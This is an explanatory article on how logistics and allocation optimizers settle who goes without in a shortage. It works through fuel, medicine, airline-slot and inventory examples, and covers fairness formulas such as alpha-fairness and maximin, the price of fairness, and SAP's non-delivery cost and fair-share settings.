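# How logistics and allocation optimizers decide who bears a shortage

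## What does it mean for an optimizer to choose who goes without?

An optimizer is a computer program that compares possible plans and returns the one that scores best on a formula. Retailers use optimizers to spread stock across warehouses, delivery firms use them to route vans, and health services use them to rank patients on waiting lists. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes how the method came to prominence during the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union began to plan large operations under limited budgets, including wood production and the allocation of air forces. When supply covers demand, the formula mostly affects what a plan costs. In a shortage, it also determines who goes without, though the people who wrote it may never have considered that.

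### A shortage of two drums

Suppose a depot holds four drums of generator fuel during a power cut, and two clinics, North and South, each want three. A drum keeps the power on at North long enough to treat ten patients. South's generator is older, so a drum there is enough for nine.

A modeler describes this problem to the program in three parts. The decision variables are the quantities the program can set, which here are *n*, the number of drums that go to North, and *s*, the number that go to South. The constraints are the conditions every plan must meet. Here, *n* + *s* cannot exceed 4, and neither clinic can take more than 3 drums. The objective function is the formula the program maximizes or minimizes. To treat as many patients as possible, the program maximizes 10*n* + 9*s*.

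Only three plans use up all the fuel in whole drums:

| Drums to North | Drums to South | Patients treated | Score if a South patient counts 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 39 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 38 | 41.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 37 | 42.4 |

The program returns the first plan, although nobody told it to put North first. North gets everything it asked for and South gets a third, only because of a difference of one patient per drum.

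The last column adds a weight, the number that sets how much one person's or group's outcome counts in the objective function. With a weight of 1.2 on South's patients, the plan changes and South gets its three drums. (The switch comes at 10/9, or about 1.11.) Leaving weights out, as the original formula did, is the same as setting them all to 1, which is a defensible choice to count a patient treated at South exactly as much as one treated at North.

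The modeler cannot avoid ranking the clinics. They want six drums and only four exist, so every plan leaves a shortfall of at least two drums, and any rule that produces a plan decides who bears it. An even split ranks South's second drum ahead of North's third. First come, first served ranks the clinics by how quickly they ask. A coin toss treats their claims as equal until the coin lands, then puts one first. Sending nothing while people argue leaves both clinics without power.

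The same holds with real patients in place of drums. *Which patients do I treat?*, an experimental study with economists and physicians, starts from the point that every allocator faces the same budget and the same patients, so any differences between their plans must come from what each is trying to achieve. An allocator who wants the largest total gain favours patients who turn treatment into benefit most efficiently, or who need very little of it. One who wants to help as many people as possible begins with those whose minimum need is smallest. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) works through a ventilator shortage under two policies: an "efficient" one, which first treats the patients who gain most, and a "fair" one, which first treats the worst-off. If there are too few ventilators even for the worst-off group, some of its members go untreated under either policy. Fairness in this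 sense changes who is at the front of the queue. It does not supply another ventilator. (Between the two extremes lie whole families of formulas, such as alpha-fairness, in which a single number sets how far the plan leans towards the worst-off.)

Modelers often try to protect people with a constraint instead of a weight, which has a different effect. If the depot's managers require that every clinic receive at least one drum, nothing changes, because South was already getting one. Laufer and colleagues call a constraint like this trivial. If the managers raise the minimum to two, the program returns the even split, with 38 patients treated, and South gets two drums but no more. Laufer and colleagues write that solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints. For example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilized flats will include the minimum number. They also compare two ways for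 a city to run its transport. A private contractor maximizes profit subject to a required level of access for poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency maximizes access subject to a budget. Both arrangements include the same two values, but they can produce very different bus routes.

### Why were there only four drums?

The example doesn't explain why the number is four. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, and Philip Bobbitt named this gap in *Tragic Choices* (1978), a study of how societies allocate things that people die for lack of. Bobbitt restated the book's distinction between first-order and second-order choices in Time during the COVID-19 pandemic. First-order choices set how much there will be, such as how many tests or ventilators to produce. Second-order choices determine who gets what there is, using rules that rank the possible recipients, which Bobbitt calls priority protocols.

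In *Tragic Choices*, a tragic choice is one in which every option sacrifices something people hold to be of fundamental value. A society that believes life is priceless still buys a limited number of dialysis machines. Because it can't honour both the belief and the budget, on Bobbitt's account it tends to disguise the choice or to move from one method to another, restoring for a while whichever value the last method neglected. According to Kirkus Reviews' 1978 review, the book examines free and manipulated markets, responsible political bodies, lotteries and custom. It finds each of them untenable alone and concludes that societies mostly cycle through mixtures. The reviewer complained that this leaves no theory of how to resolve the tension, and that the book doesn't consider whether a society should turn down some technologies because they create new scarcities.

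*Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory* (Hackney, 2014) retells a story Calabresi later used to illustrate the first-order choice. An evil deity offers a gift that will make life more enjoyable, in exchange for a thousand random, horrible deaths a year. Most people recoil. Calabresi's real-life example is the car, and his point is that society has already accepted such a bargain but prefers not to look at it. He also objected to judging these bargains by their total benefit. If the very rich gain many years of life by shortening the lives of the very poor, he did not consider that a gain, "even if the total of additional life-years comes out 'in the ..." In optimization terms, he was objecting to an objective function that adds up everyone's benefit and ignores how it is distributed.

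The evidence that societies hide these choices consists of historical cases, and the claim is hard to test because a well-hidden choice leaves little evidence. During the pandemic, according to Bobbitt, University Medical Center in Paterson, New Jersey, and Elmhurst Hospital in Queens withdrew their triage protocols after the documents became public. Withdrawing a protocol leaves the shortage in place and passes the decision to individual doctors, each of whom owes loyalty to the patient in front of them. The result can be gross inequality between patients whom no one ever compared. Bobbitt doubted that the choices could stay hidden, because researchers would collect data that revealed them.

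Most allocation software handles only the second-order choice. The modeler enters the supply as a fixed number and the program divides it. This is often reasonable, because supply is fixed when a hospital has one liver and two patients who need it now. Over longer periods supply can often be increased, but the program still treats it as fixed. In the fuel example, no setting of the weights will return the plan "buy two more drums", even if the drums are cheap. A hospital can improve its allocation formula every year without reconsidering the purchase that made the formula necessary. Laufer and colleagues describe the general habit, in which modelers split a large problem into parts and feed the solution of one part into the next as a fixed parameter. They warn that this can produce narrow optimizations that don't serve the wider system.

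In *Efficient Ethical Principles for Making Fatal Choices*, Viscusi (2021), an economist of risk, argues against medical ethicists that the analysis should start before a shortage, not in a lifeboat situation where there are already too few places. Viscusi would ask people how much treatment they would pay to have available when each of them faces only a small risk of needing it. Economists measure this with the value of a statistical life, which they calculate from how much money people trade for small changes in risk. Since older people also value reducing their risks highly, Viscusi argues, the answer would favour more protection than some ethicists' age-based rules allow.

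This seems right as a criticism of planning but much less useful during an emergency. A society can run short however much it buys, and then someone needs a second-order rule for deciding who goes without. Willingness to pay also rises with wealth. Government agencies reduce that effect by using average values across broad groups, which is itself a decision to weight people equally.

### Money against lives, and lives against lives

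Viscusi's method asks people to put a price on survival, and many people find that offensive in a way that choosing between two patients is not. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied the difference in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They call a value sacred when a moral community treats it as infinitely important, so that merely comparing it with ordinary goods degrades it. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against a secular one, typically a life against money. A tragic trade-off sets a sacred value against another sacred value, such as one life against another. (This is narrower than Calabresi and Bobbitt's use of "tragic", which covers the budget decision as well.)

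In one of their experiments, 228 people read about Robert, who directs health care management at a major hospital. In the tragic version, Robert has one liver and two desperately ill boys, aged five and six. In the taboo version, he can either save the five-year-old, Johnny, or spend the $1,000,000 the transplant would cost on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and salaries to recruit talented doctors. The researchers also varied whether Robert decided quickly and easily or after long, difficult thought, and whether he saved Johnny. Each participant read one of the eight resulting versions. The researchers combined participants' ratings of the decision into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

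In the taboo version, outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when Robert saved Johnny. In the tragic version it made almost no difference which boy lived (3.72 for Johnny, 3.81 for the other child). The more surprising result concerns deliberation:

| | Quick, easy decision | Slow, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo trade-off (a life or $1,000,000) | 3.23 | 4.48 |
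| Tragic trade-off (one life or another) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants thought Robert was haggling if he took time to choose between a child and a million dollars, and they judged him more harshly for it even when he chose to save Johnny. When the choice was between two children, they saw taking time as a sign of respect.

These reactions were to a short invented story about a human administrator, so they don't show how people would judge a hospital that handed the decision to software. They do suggest that people might object, since a program that picks between two patients in a fraction of a second resembles the Robert who decided quickly and easily. The taboo isn't universal either. In a companion experiment with student political activists, proposals to buy and sell body parts, votes or adoption rights outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but barely troubled libertarians. Tetlock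 and colleagues also note that what people say about sacred values can differ from what they do.

The experiment, read alongside Calabresi and Bobbitt, suggests why institutions might prefer to start from a fixed supply. The first-order decision largely trades money against lives, which is taboo. Once someone has entered the budget as a constraint, the remaining choice trades lives against lives, which people will tolerate if it looks solemn enough. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone has reframed it as routine or tragic. Participants in these experiments weren't reading mathematical models, so applying the finding to optimizers is conjecture. Still, a supply limit in a list of constraints looks very routine. Some planning models instead put the taboo comparison in the objective function, as a money penalty for each unit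 of unmet demand.

### Five places to look

A reader who wants to know what a model assumes about people should not stop at the objective function. A value choice can sit in any of these places:

- The weights, which fix how much one person's outcome, or one goal, counts against another.
- The thing counted, such as patients treated, years of life gained or orders filled.
- The constraints and exclusions, which set minimum shares and remove some people or options before any comparison begins.
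- The time horizon: if the count stops after five years, a patient who would gain thirty scores the same as one who would gain five.
- The defaults, meaning what happens when data are missing or two claims tie. A clinic that hasn't reported its needs may enter the table as a clinic that needs nothing.

Weights are the most visible of the five, but even they depend on less visible decisions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) asks people how they would trade off six outcomes of the allocation system, including the average life-years gained per donor and the average miles per donor. The researchers first rescale every outcome to run from 0 to 1. The weight on life-years is then the value of moving from the bottom of the chosen range to the top, so whoever chooses the range also influences the weight.

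Agreeing on what to count can be harder than agreeing on how much weight to give it. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* describes how a principle is turned into an indicator, and offers life expectancy as a possible indicator of need when hospitals allocate kidneys. But life expectancy after a transplant arguably measures benefit, and the patient with the greatest need may not be the one who would benefit most. Officials have the same difficulty without software. In *There for the safety net, not the dreams*, an interview study of Dutch municipal decision-makers who allocate social care, many participants wanted people with the greatest need to come first but struggled to specify who those people were. One remarked that whether someone is truly dependent "is something we can certainly disagree on". A committee can leave that disagreement unresolved, but an optimizer needs a numerical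 value for need, so its modeler has to choose one.

Defaults such as tie-breaking rules get the least attention, perhaps because they seem like technicalities. But the definition of a tie can change who gets treated. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* surveyed lay people about rationing in neonatal intensive care. When only one infant could have treatment, most respondents chose the one with the better predicted outcome or the cheaper care. But when one infant could expect to live 40 years and the other 41, two thirds wanted to toss a coin. A program that maximizes life-years will always pick the infant with 41 years unless someone specifies how small a difference to ignore.

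A model alone doesn't reveal how a value choice got into it, or why one is missing. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a shirt company whose program picks the cheapest textile supplier, which turns out to run a dangerous factory. The formula has no term for working conditions, but it would look the same whether the designers never thought about the workers or considered them and left them out. Determining which happened requires evidence about the designers.

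## How does the choice of formula change who gets what?

In the fuel example, the modeler helped South by putting a weight of 1.2 on its patients. With a weight like this, the modeler chooses the favoured party in advance, and South stays favoured even if it ends up with more than North. Most formulas for fair allocation instead favour whoever ends up with least, so the modeler doesn't need to know beforehand who that will be. Economists call such a formula a social welfare function. It combines the parties' benefits from a plan, called their utilities, into one score.

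### Five formulas and one hundred doses

Suppose a health service has 100 doses of a medicine to divide between two clinics, A and B, and either clinic could use them all. A dose produces 3 units of health at A but only 1 at B, perhaps because B's patients are frailer. If A gets *x* doses and B gets the rest, A's utility is 3*x* and B's is 100 − *x*. A therefore loses three units of health for every unit B gains.

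Write *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ for the utilities of *n* parties. The five formulas are:

- The utilitarian sum, *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ, which counts a unit of health the same wherever it goes.
- Maximin, min(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ), where only the worst-off party's utility affects the score.
- Leximax, which repeats maximin in order. The optimizer makes the smallest utility as large as possible, holds it there, then raises the second smallest, and so on.
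- Proportional fairness, log *u*₁ + … + log *u*ₙ. Doubling a party's utility adds the same amount to the score whether the party started with 1 unit or 100.
- Alpha-fairness, which adds up *u*ᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α) over all the parties. At α = 1, where this would divide by zero, it becomes proportional fairness. At α = 0 it is the utilitarian sum, and as α grows the plan approaches maximin.

Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, explain that α sets how much a richer party can give up for each unit a poorer one gains without lowering the score. That amount is (*u*_rich / *u*_poor)^α units, so a party with twice as much can lose 2 units at α = 1 and 4 units at α = 2.

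This is enough to solve the clinic problem by hand. Moving a dose from A to B reduces A's health by three times as much as it raises B's, so the optimizer keeps moving doses to B until (*u*_A / *u*_B)^α = 3. At α = 1, A and B each get 50 doses, and A ends up with three times B's health. At α = 2, A ends up with √3, or about 1.73, times B's health.

| Formula | Doses to A | Doses to B | Health at A | Health at B | Total health | Price of fairness |
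|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| α = 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 225 | 25 | 250 | 16.7% |
| Proportional (α = 1) | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 33.3% |
| α = 2 | 36.6 | 63.4 | 109.8 | 63.4 | 173.2 | 42.3% |
| Maximin and leximax | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 150 | 50% |

The clinic that gets more out of each dose receives the larger share when α is below 1 and the smaller share when α is above 1. When α is exactly 1, the split is 50/50 regardless of yield, and would stay so even if a dose produced 30 units at A.

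Maximin and leximax agree here only because the doses run out. Suppose B could use just 20 doses. Its health can't exceed 20 units, so the maximin score stops rising once A also has 20, which takes fewer than 7 doses. The other 73 could go unused without lowering the score, but under leximax they go to A. Chen and Hooker point out this waste and a second problem, which leximax doesn't fix. If B could use every dose but each produced only 0.1 units of health there, about 97 doses would go to B under either formula, and each clinic would end up with fewer than 10 units.

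### What does fairness cost?

The last column of the table gives the price of fairness, the share of the greatest possible total that a fairer plan gives up. For α = 1 it is (300 − 200) / 300, or a third. Three operations researchers, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis, introduced the measure in *The Price of Fairness* (2011) and proved limits on how high it can go. With *n* parties, the price is at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* for proportional fairness and 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² for maximin:

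| Parties | Highest price, proportional fairness | Highest price, maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

The clinics pay 33% and 50%, far above the limits for two parties. They can do so because the theorem assumes that every party would reach the same utility if it were given everything, while A could reach 300 and B only 100. (It also assumes that the possible outcomes form a convex set, meaning roughly that any blend of two possible outcomes is possible too.)

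Modelers often meet the assumption by rescaling utilities so that each party's maximum is 1. In the clinic example, each clinic's utility would become its share of the doses. Every plan that used all the doses would then have the same total utility, and the price of fairness would drop to zero. But the rescaling would erase the fact that a dose does three times as much good at A, which was the only reason for the conflict.

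In *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) derived limits on the loss that apply even when the parties' maxima differ. They also tightened the original limit for two equal parties under proportional fairness from 8.6% to 6.7%. For maxima of 300 and 100, their formula gives 33.3%, the same loss as in the clinic example at α = 1, so no case with those maxima can lose more. As one party's maximum grows relative to everyone else's, the limit approaches 1 − 1/*n*, or 50% for two parties.

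The phrase "price of fairness" suggests that the total is what has value and that fairness is an expense. In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) add the opposite measure, the price of efficiency, which is the share of the worst-off party's maximin utility that is lost under a plan. In the clinic example, B would get 75 units under maximin, so the price of efficiency is 100% under the sum, 33% at α = 1 and 15% at α = 2.

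### Four airlines in bad weather

Bertsimas and colleagues then tried the formulas on flight data. When bad weather reduces the capacity of US airspace, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to share out the remaining take-off and landing slots. At the time, it assigned them in the order of the original schedule. Researchers had proposed optimizers that were expected to cut total delay by close to 10%, but nobody had put them into use. One of the main reasons was that the models didn't address whether the airlines would share the gains equitably.

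The case study covered four airlines with about 4,000 flights a day among 54 airports. An airline's utility was the number of minutes of delay it saved compared with the FAA's existing rule. (A minute of delay in the air counted as 1.5 minutes on the ground, because it burns more fuel and is less safe.) These are the results for 13 May 2005, in minutes:

| | Delay under the existing rule | Saved under the sum | Saved at α = 2 | Saved under maximin |
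|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 | 13,985 | 0 | 930 | 967.5 |
| Airline 2 | 7,182 | 990 | 945 | 967.5 |
| Airline 3 | 15,239 | 990 | 945 | 967.5 |
| Airline 4 | 10,415 | 2,250 | 1,087.5 | 967.5 |
| Total | 46,821 | 4,230 | 3,907.5 | 3,870 |

When the formula maximized total savings, Airline 1 saved nothing and Airline 4 received more than half the total. Maximin gave all four airlines the same saving and reduced the total by only 8.5%, far below the 36% limit on that reduction for four parties. Setting α = 2 reduced the total by 7.6%, and the worst-off airline's saving was within 4% of what it received under maximin.

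So fairness reduced the total benefit only slightly that day, at least on this measure. But the utilities are improvements over the old rule, not the delays themselves. Maximin gives Airline 3 the same relief as Airline 2, although Airline 3 started with more than twice the delay. The "worst-off" airline is therefore the one that gained least, which may not be the one with the most stranded passengers.

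### A setting people can interpret

Chen and Hooker survey nineteen fairness criteria and repeatedly complain that the settings mean little to the people who must choose them. One common scheme uses a number between 0 and 1 to control the mix of the total and a measure of equality such as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount. But if the total is in years of life, it's hard to say what a setting of 0.3 means, because the Gini coefficient has no unit. They also consider equality a poor substitute for fairness because it gives no particular priority to people who have little. Evening out wealth among millionaires can improve the coefficient as much as helping the very poor.

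Chen and Hooker credit alpha-fairness with putting the less advantaged first, but find no interpretation of α apart from its role in the formula. They also object to some of the outcomes it ranks as equal. At α = 1, two parties with 100 units each score the same as one party with 1 unit and another with 10,000. They note that this anomaly disappears below α = 1. But at α = 0.5, two parties with 100 units each score the same as one party with 400 and another with nothing.

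Their alternative uses a threshold, Δ, measured in the same units as utility. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, start from an earlier rule by Hooker and H. P. Williams, under which anyone within Δ of the worst-off party counts as disadvantaged. For two parties, the score is:

- *u*₁ + *u*₂, if the utilities differ by Δ or more;
- 2 × min(*u*₁, *u*₂) + Δ, if they are closer than that.

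The rule follows maximin until equality would reduce the total too much, then switches to maximizing the total. A hospital committee would find it much easier to discuss whether patients within five life-years of the worst-off deserve priority than whether α should be 1.5.

With more than two parties, the earlier rule treated every disadvantaged party as if it had only as much utility as the worst-off, so the others' actual levels made no difference. Chen and Hooker fix this by solving a series of problems. The first sets the lowest utility, the second holds that fixed and gives priority to the next lowest, and so on until the next party is more than Δ above the bottom. The optimizer then maximizes the total utility of the remaining parties. On a health care problem and an earthquake shelter problem of realistic size, this took at most 18 seconds for each value of Δ.

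One limit of the method is that the effects of Δ can be hard to foresee, even though Δ itself is easy to explain. In the clinic example, sending everything to A scores 300, and the 25/75 split scores 150 + Δ. If Δ is below 150, A gets all the doses; if it is above 150, B gets 75 of them. With two parties the rule always picks one of these extremes, so a committee that raised Δ from 149 to 151 would move three quarters of the supply from A to B.

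Chen and Hooker's survey also describes a reversed version, which maximizes total utility until inequality becomes too great. Extra utility for a party already more than Δ above the lowest adds nothing to the score. This suits the clinics better because Δ is then the largest health gap the plan will allow between them. Setting Δ to 0 gives the 25/75 split, 100 gives 50/50, and 300 sends everything to A. A manager who limits the gap to 100 units gets the same plan as α = 1 without needing to know what α is.

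Even the improved method can return a plan that looks wrong. In one of Chen and Hooker's examples, with Δ = 5, four people can receive utilities of (1, 2, 8, 9), (2, 3, 7, 8) or (1, 2, 3, 12). The method returns the first plan, although the second has the same total and gives the worst-off person twice as much. The second is ruled out because the third plan scores highest in the first round, which fixes the lowest utility at 1, even though the third plan is itself rejected in a later round. Chen and Hooker leave open whether this is a weakness of the method or a sign of how complex the balance is.

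Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024), in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, take another route. They keep the original objective and add a constraint with a setting, ε, that runs from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (everyone gets the same):

(1 − ε + ε√*n*) × √(*u*₁² + … + *u*ₙ²) ≤ *u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ

Each value of ε corresponds to a minimum score on Jain's index, a measure of equality that engineers already use, so ε is easier to choose for someone who already has a target score. Raising ε can never increase the best achievable total. In the clinic example, ε = 0.5 gives A about 58 doses. Because Jain's index measures equality, Chen and Hooker's objection to treating equality as fairness applies here too.

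### Who decides which alpha is right?

The mathematics doesn't determine which α is right. Each row of the clinic table is the best plan by its own formula, so running the optimizer again can't show which one to choose.

Some theorists have tried to derive the right formula from basic principles. In his theory of bargaining, John Nash derived α = 1 from a few axioms, one of which requires the solution to stay the same if someone rescales a party's utility. Chen and Hooker reply that this axiom rules out comparing one person's benefit with another's, which judgements of fairness seem to need. The axiom is also why the 50/50 split ignores how much good a dose does at each clinic. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who didn't know their own place in society would agree to make the worst place as good as possible. That supports maximin, but Rawls intended the principle only for the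 design of social institutions, so applying it to a shipment of medicine requires further argument.

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest choosing α by how much could be lost. With four parties of equal potential, a manager willing to give up at most 20% of the total can set α at about 0.5 and rely on the worst-case limit to cap the loss. A manager who wants the highest possible price of fairness to equal the highest possible price of efficiency would choose 2. They argue that a manager considering a value above 2 might as well use maximin, since the extra loss is small.

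They prefer these worst-case limits to curves based on past data, because airlines would argue over which days to include. A rule that the airlines accept before anyone knows the weather is also harder to skew in favour of one of them. The drawback is that the limits are cautious. On 13 May 2005, the loss would have been only 5% with α = 0.5, and even with maximin it would have stayed well within a 20% limit.

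This is a useful way to organize the decision, but it still requires a value judgement, because someone has to say why 20% is acceptable and 30% is not. Adding up everyone's benefit requires one too, because it sets α to 0, usually without the modeler having to defend that choice. The lack of a correct α is a reason to show the people responsible several plans and how much total benefit each gives up, or to involve the public in choosing, but not a reason to default to 0.

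### What counts as a benefit?

More fundamentally, all these results depend on how the modeler measures utility. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, note that the right measure varies with the application. It can be the quantity of goods received, money gained or saved, or quality-adjusted life-years, which count both length of life and health. (For a warehouse, it might be the share of each order filled.) The measure can also count each extra unit for less than the last, if it does less good.

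Suppose a modeler believes that the real benefit to a clinic is the square root of its units of health, and maximizes the plain sum of those benefits. The program gives 75 doses to A and 25 to B, the same plan as for α = 0.5. This modeler has made a factual claim about diminishing returns, but the program is identical to that of a modeler who chose α = 0.5 on moral grounds, to favour the worse-off. Bertsimas and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the two kinds of function.

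The split can also depend on whether the modeler counts patients' total health or only their gain from the medicine. If B's patients would have 50 units of health without any medicine, counting total health reduces B's share under α = 1 from 50 doses, an equal split, to 25. Under the sum, B's share is the same either way.

Maximin can produce different allocations depending on how each party's outcome is measured. Cao and colleagues compare each party's utility with the most that party could get. By this measure, the fairest split of the doses is 50/50 rather than 25/75, because each clinic then reaches half its potential. Chen and Hooker criticize a bargaining rule that uses the same comparison, because under it treatment resources could go to people with colds so that they reach the same fraction of their potential health as patients with kidney failure.

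One reply is to use α = 1, which gives the same allocation whatever the unit. But it does so by ignoring differences in how much good a dose does, and the result still depends on the starting point. A better reply is that many problems have a defensible common unit, such as minutes of delay or life-years, and that modelers can test whether their conclusions hold under a different measure.

Bertsimas and colleagues ran such a test by repeating the airline study with passengers' delays in place of flights' delays. Airlines 3 and 4 carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two. On 13 May 2005, the share of total savings lost by using maximin instead of maximizing the sum rose from 8.5% to 30.9%. On the other day studied, 27 July 2006, maximizing the sum left Airlines 2 and 4 with no savings when delays were counted by flight, and Airlines 1 and 2 with none when they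 were counted by passenger. Maximizing the sum left at least one airline with no savings on both days under both measures, but the choice of measure helped determine which.

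## How do inventory systems decide which customers run short?

Companies that sell goods rarely set a value of alpha. Their inventory software usually minimizes a total cost that includes a penalty for each unit a customer wanted and didn't get. In a shortage, the customers with the smallest penalties tend to go without. In the standard model, the penalty is the profit lost on a missed sale, which may have little to do with how badly the customer needs the goods.

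### The newsvendor rule

The standard model, called the newsvendor model, describes a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses *s*, the shortage cost, for each paper they are short and *h*, the holding cost, for each paper left over. The holding cost here includes any loss of value.

Suppose the seller has *q* papers and considers buying one more. If demand turns out to be higher than *q*, the extra paper saves *s*. Otherwise it costs *h*. Buying it therefore pays as long as

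P(demand > *q*) × *s* > P(demand ≤ *q*) × *h*.

The two sides balance when P(demand ≤ *q*) = *s* / (*s* + *h*). If that ratio is 0.75, the seller should buy enough papers to cover demand on three days out of four.

The same rule treats customers differently when their shortage costs differ. For example, a wholesaler might keep separate stock for two shops, each with weekly demand equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units. The wholesaler pays 1 per unit, can't resell leftovers, and charges 4 per unit to Shop A and 2 to Shop B. A missed sale therefore costs 3 at A and 1 at B.

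| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage cost | 3 | 1 |
| Holding cost | 1 | 1 |
| *s* / (*s* + *h*) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Stock | 125 | 100 |
| Weeks with a shortage | 25% | 50% |
| Average units missing per week | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| Share of total demand met | 96.9% | 87.5% |

Shop B runs short twice as often as Shop A and misses four times as many units, although both want the same amount. The wholesaler may have applied one sensible rule to each shop in turn without ever comparing them. If Shop B is the only place in its village that sells infant formula, this doesn't affect the stock unless someone includes it in *s*.

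### Holding back the last units

When customers share a stock, a supplier can protect some of them by refusing others before it runs out. Suppose a depot gets one delivery a week. Routine customers order on Monday morning and urgent ones order during the rest of the week. Each unit of unmet demand costs 20 if the customer is routine and 100 if the customer is urgent.

With *k* units on the shelf, selling one to a routine customer saves 20 now. It costs 100 later if urgent customers turn out to want all *k*. Leaving holding costs aside, the depot should sell only if

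100 × P(urgent demand ≥ *k*) < 20.

If urgent orders arrive at random and average three units a week, they have a 35.3% chance of reaching four units in a week and an 18.5% chance of reaching five. The depot therefore uses threshold rationing, serving routine customers until four units remain and keeping those for urgent orders. The threshold would be three units if the routine shortage cost were 50, and six if it were 5.

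A routine customer can therefore get nothing while four units sit on the shelf. In about two weeks out of three, at least one of those units will still be there when the next delivery arrives. Holding them back may be right if "urgent" means that a patient is bleeding, but the arithmetic is the same if the protected customers are those with larger contracts.

### Non-delivery costs in SAP's software

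SAP, a German company, sells some of the most widely used planning software. It has about 2,000 customers for its supply chain optimization, according to a set of slides from inside the company, *Optimization in Digital Supply Chain* (Witzig, 2024). Those customers together brew more than 77% of the world's beer.

In a blog post on the mathematics of its planning program, SAP explains that the program multiplies the undelivered amount of each demand by a non-delivery cost. It adds the result to the costs of production, transport, procurement and inventory, then looks for the plan with the lowest total. When goods are scarce and other costs are equal, the program gives priority to the demand with the highest non-delivery cost.

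The formula can also leave a customer short when nothing is scarce. If making and shipping a unit costs 210 and the non-delivery cost is 200, the cheapest plan is not to deliver. A distant customer can therefore go without simply because shipping there costs too much. To check for a similar problem with procurement costs, SAP's blog suggests setting them close to zero and seeing whether deliveries increase.

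In SAP's training exercise *Optimizer Run Details*, three customers each want 1,000 phones, and the factory can make 480 a day. The non-delivery costs are 1,200 for Customer 3, 500 for Customer 2 and 200 for Customer 1. The program serves Customer 3 first, then Customer 2, and Customer 1 gets whatever is left. Customer 1's value of 200 is the default for every customer without a rule of its own, so nobody in the exercise chose it for Customer 1 in particular.

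Planners can choose non-delivery costs in several ways. SAP's *Prioritization of Customer Demands and Demands with High Volume*, which documents an older product, lets them use the selling price, much as in the newsvendor example. It also lets them attach higher penalties to large quantities, which puts big orders ahead of small ones. In the newer software, planners can instead rank groups of demands, and the program converts each rank into a penalty. SAP's *Outlining How to Achieve Fair Share for Demands* gives the formula:

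non-delivery cost = weight × (1 + 1 / (priority + 1)).

With a weight of 1,000, it produces these penalties:

| Priority | Non-delivery cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1,333 |
| 3 | 1,250 |
| 9 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 1,091 |

The values assigned to priorities 1 and 2 differ by 167, while those for priorities 9 and 10 differ by only 9. If a unit costs 10 more to ship to a priority 9 customer than to a priority 10 customer, the program serves priority 10 first. A planner looking at a list from 1 to 10 could easily miss this.

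These penalties don't have to estimate real harm. In its training material on fair share, SAP warns that true costs can make the model too complex and suggests "notional or modeling costs" instead. This is reasonable engineering advice, but it means a non-delivery cost of 82,000 may indicate only a customer's priority relative to others.

An optimizer may not handle smaller customers individually. SAP's *Understanding Consensus Demand, Demand Priority and Fulfillment* recommends detailed attention only for the top accounts and suggests grouping the rest under a label such as "ALLOTHER", partly because the optimizer runs faster with fewer customers. The optimizer then determines only how much the group gets, and a later step has to divide that amount among the customers in it.

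### What does "fair share" do?

SAP's software has a setting called fair share, which is meant to stop one customer from getting everything before another gets anything. In one version, the software divides each customer's demand into segments and adds an extra penalty for leaving the earlier ones unfilled, so it tends to fill everyone's first segment before anyone's second. SAP allows up to ten segments and recommends four or five. With four, the fill rates of two equally ranked demands can still differ by 25 percentage points.

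When claims aren't equally ranked, the results can surprise the people running the program. SAP's support note *Optimizer with fair-share fulfill lower non-delivery costs demand* describes a run with four segments and 700 units of supply. Demand was 500 units in each of two categories, CAT1, with a non-delivery cost of 80,000, and CAT2, with a cost of 82,000. The user expected the program to fill CAT2 completely before giving anything to CAT1.

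| | CAT1 | CAT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 200 | 500 |
| What the program delivered | 250 | 450 |
| Equal fill rates | 350 | 350 |

The extra penalties can account for this. Suppose they fall by 1,500 from each segment of 125 units to the next:

| Segment | Extra penalty | CAT1 total | CAT2 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 84,500 | 86,500 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 83,000 | 85,000 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 81,500 | 83,500 |
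| 4 | 0 | 80,000 | 82,000 |

The program works down from the highest total, filling three segments for CAT2 and two for CAT1, which uses 625 units. The last 75 go to CAT2's fourth segment, whose total of 82,000 is just above the 81,500 for CAT1's third. CAT1 therefore receives 250 units and CAT2 receives 450. The step of 1,500 is illustrative, but any equal step between 1,000 and 2,000 gives the same deliveries. A smaller step would restore strict priority, and a larger one would give CAT1 325 units and CAT2 375. The split therefore depends on the size of a penalty the program adds internally, as well as on the two the planner entered.

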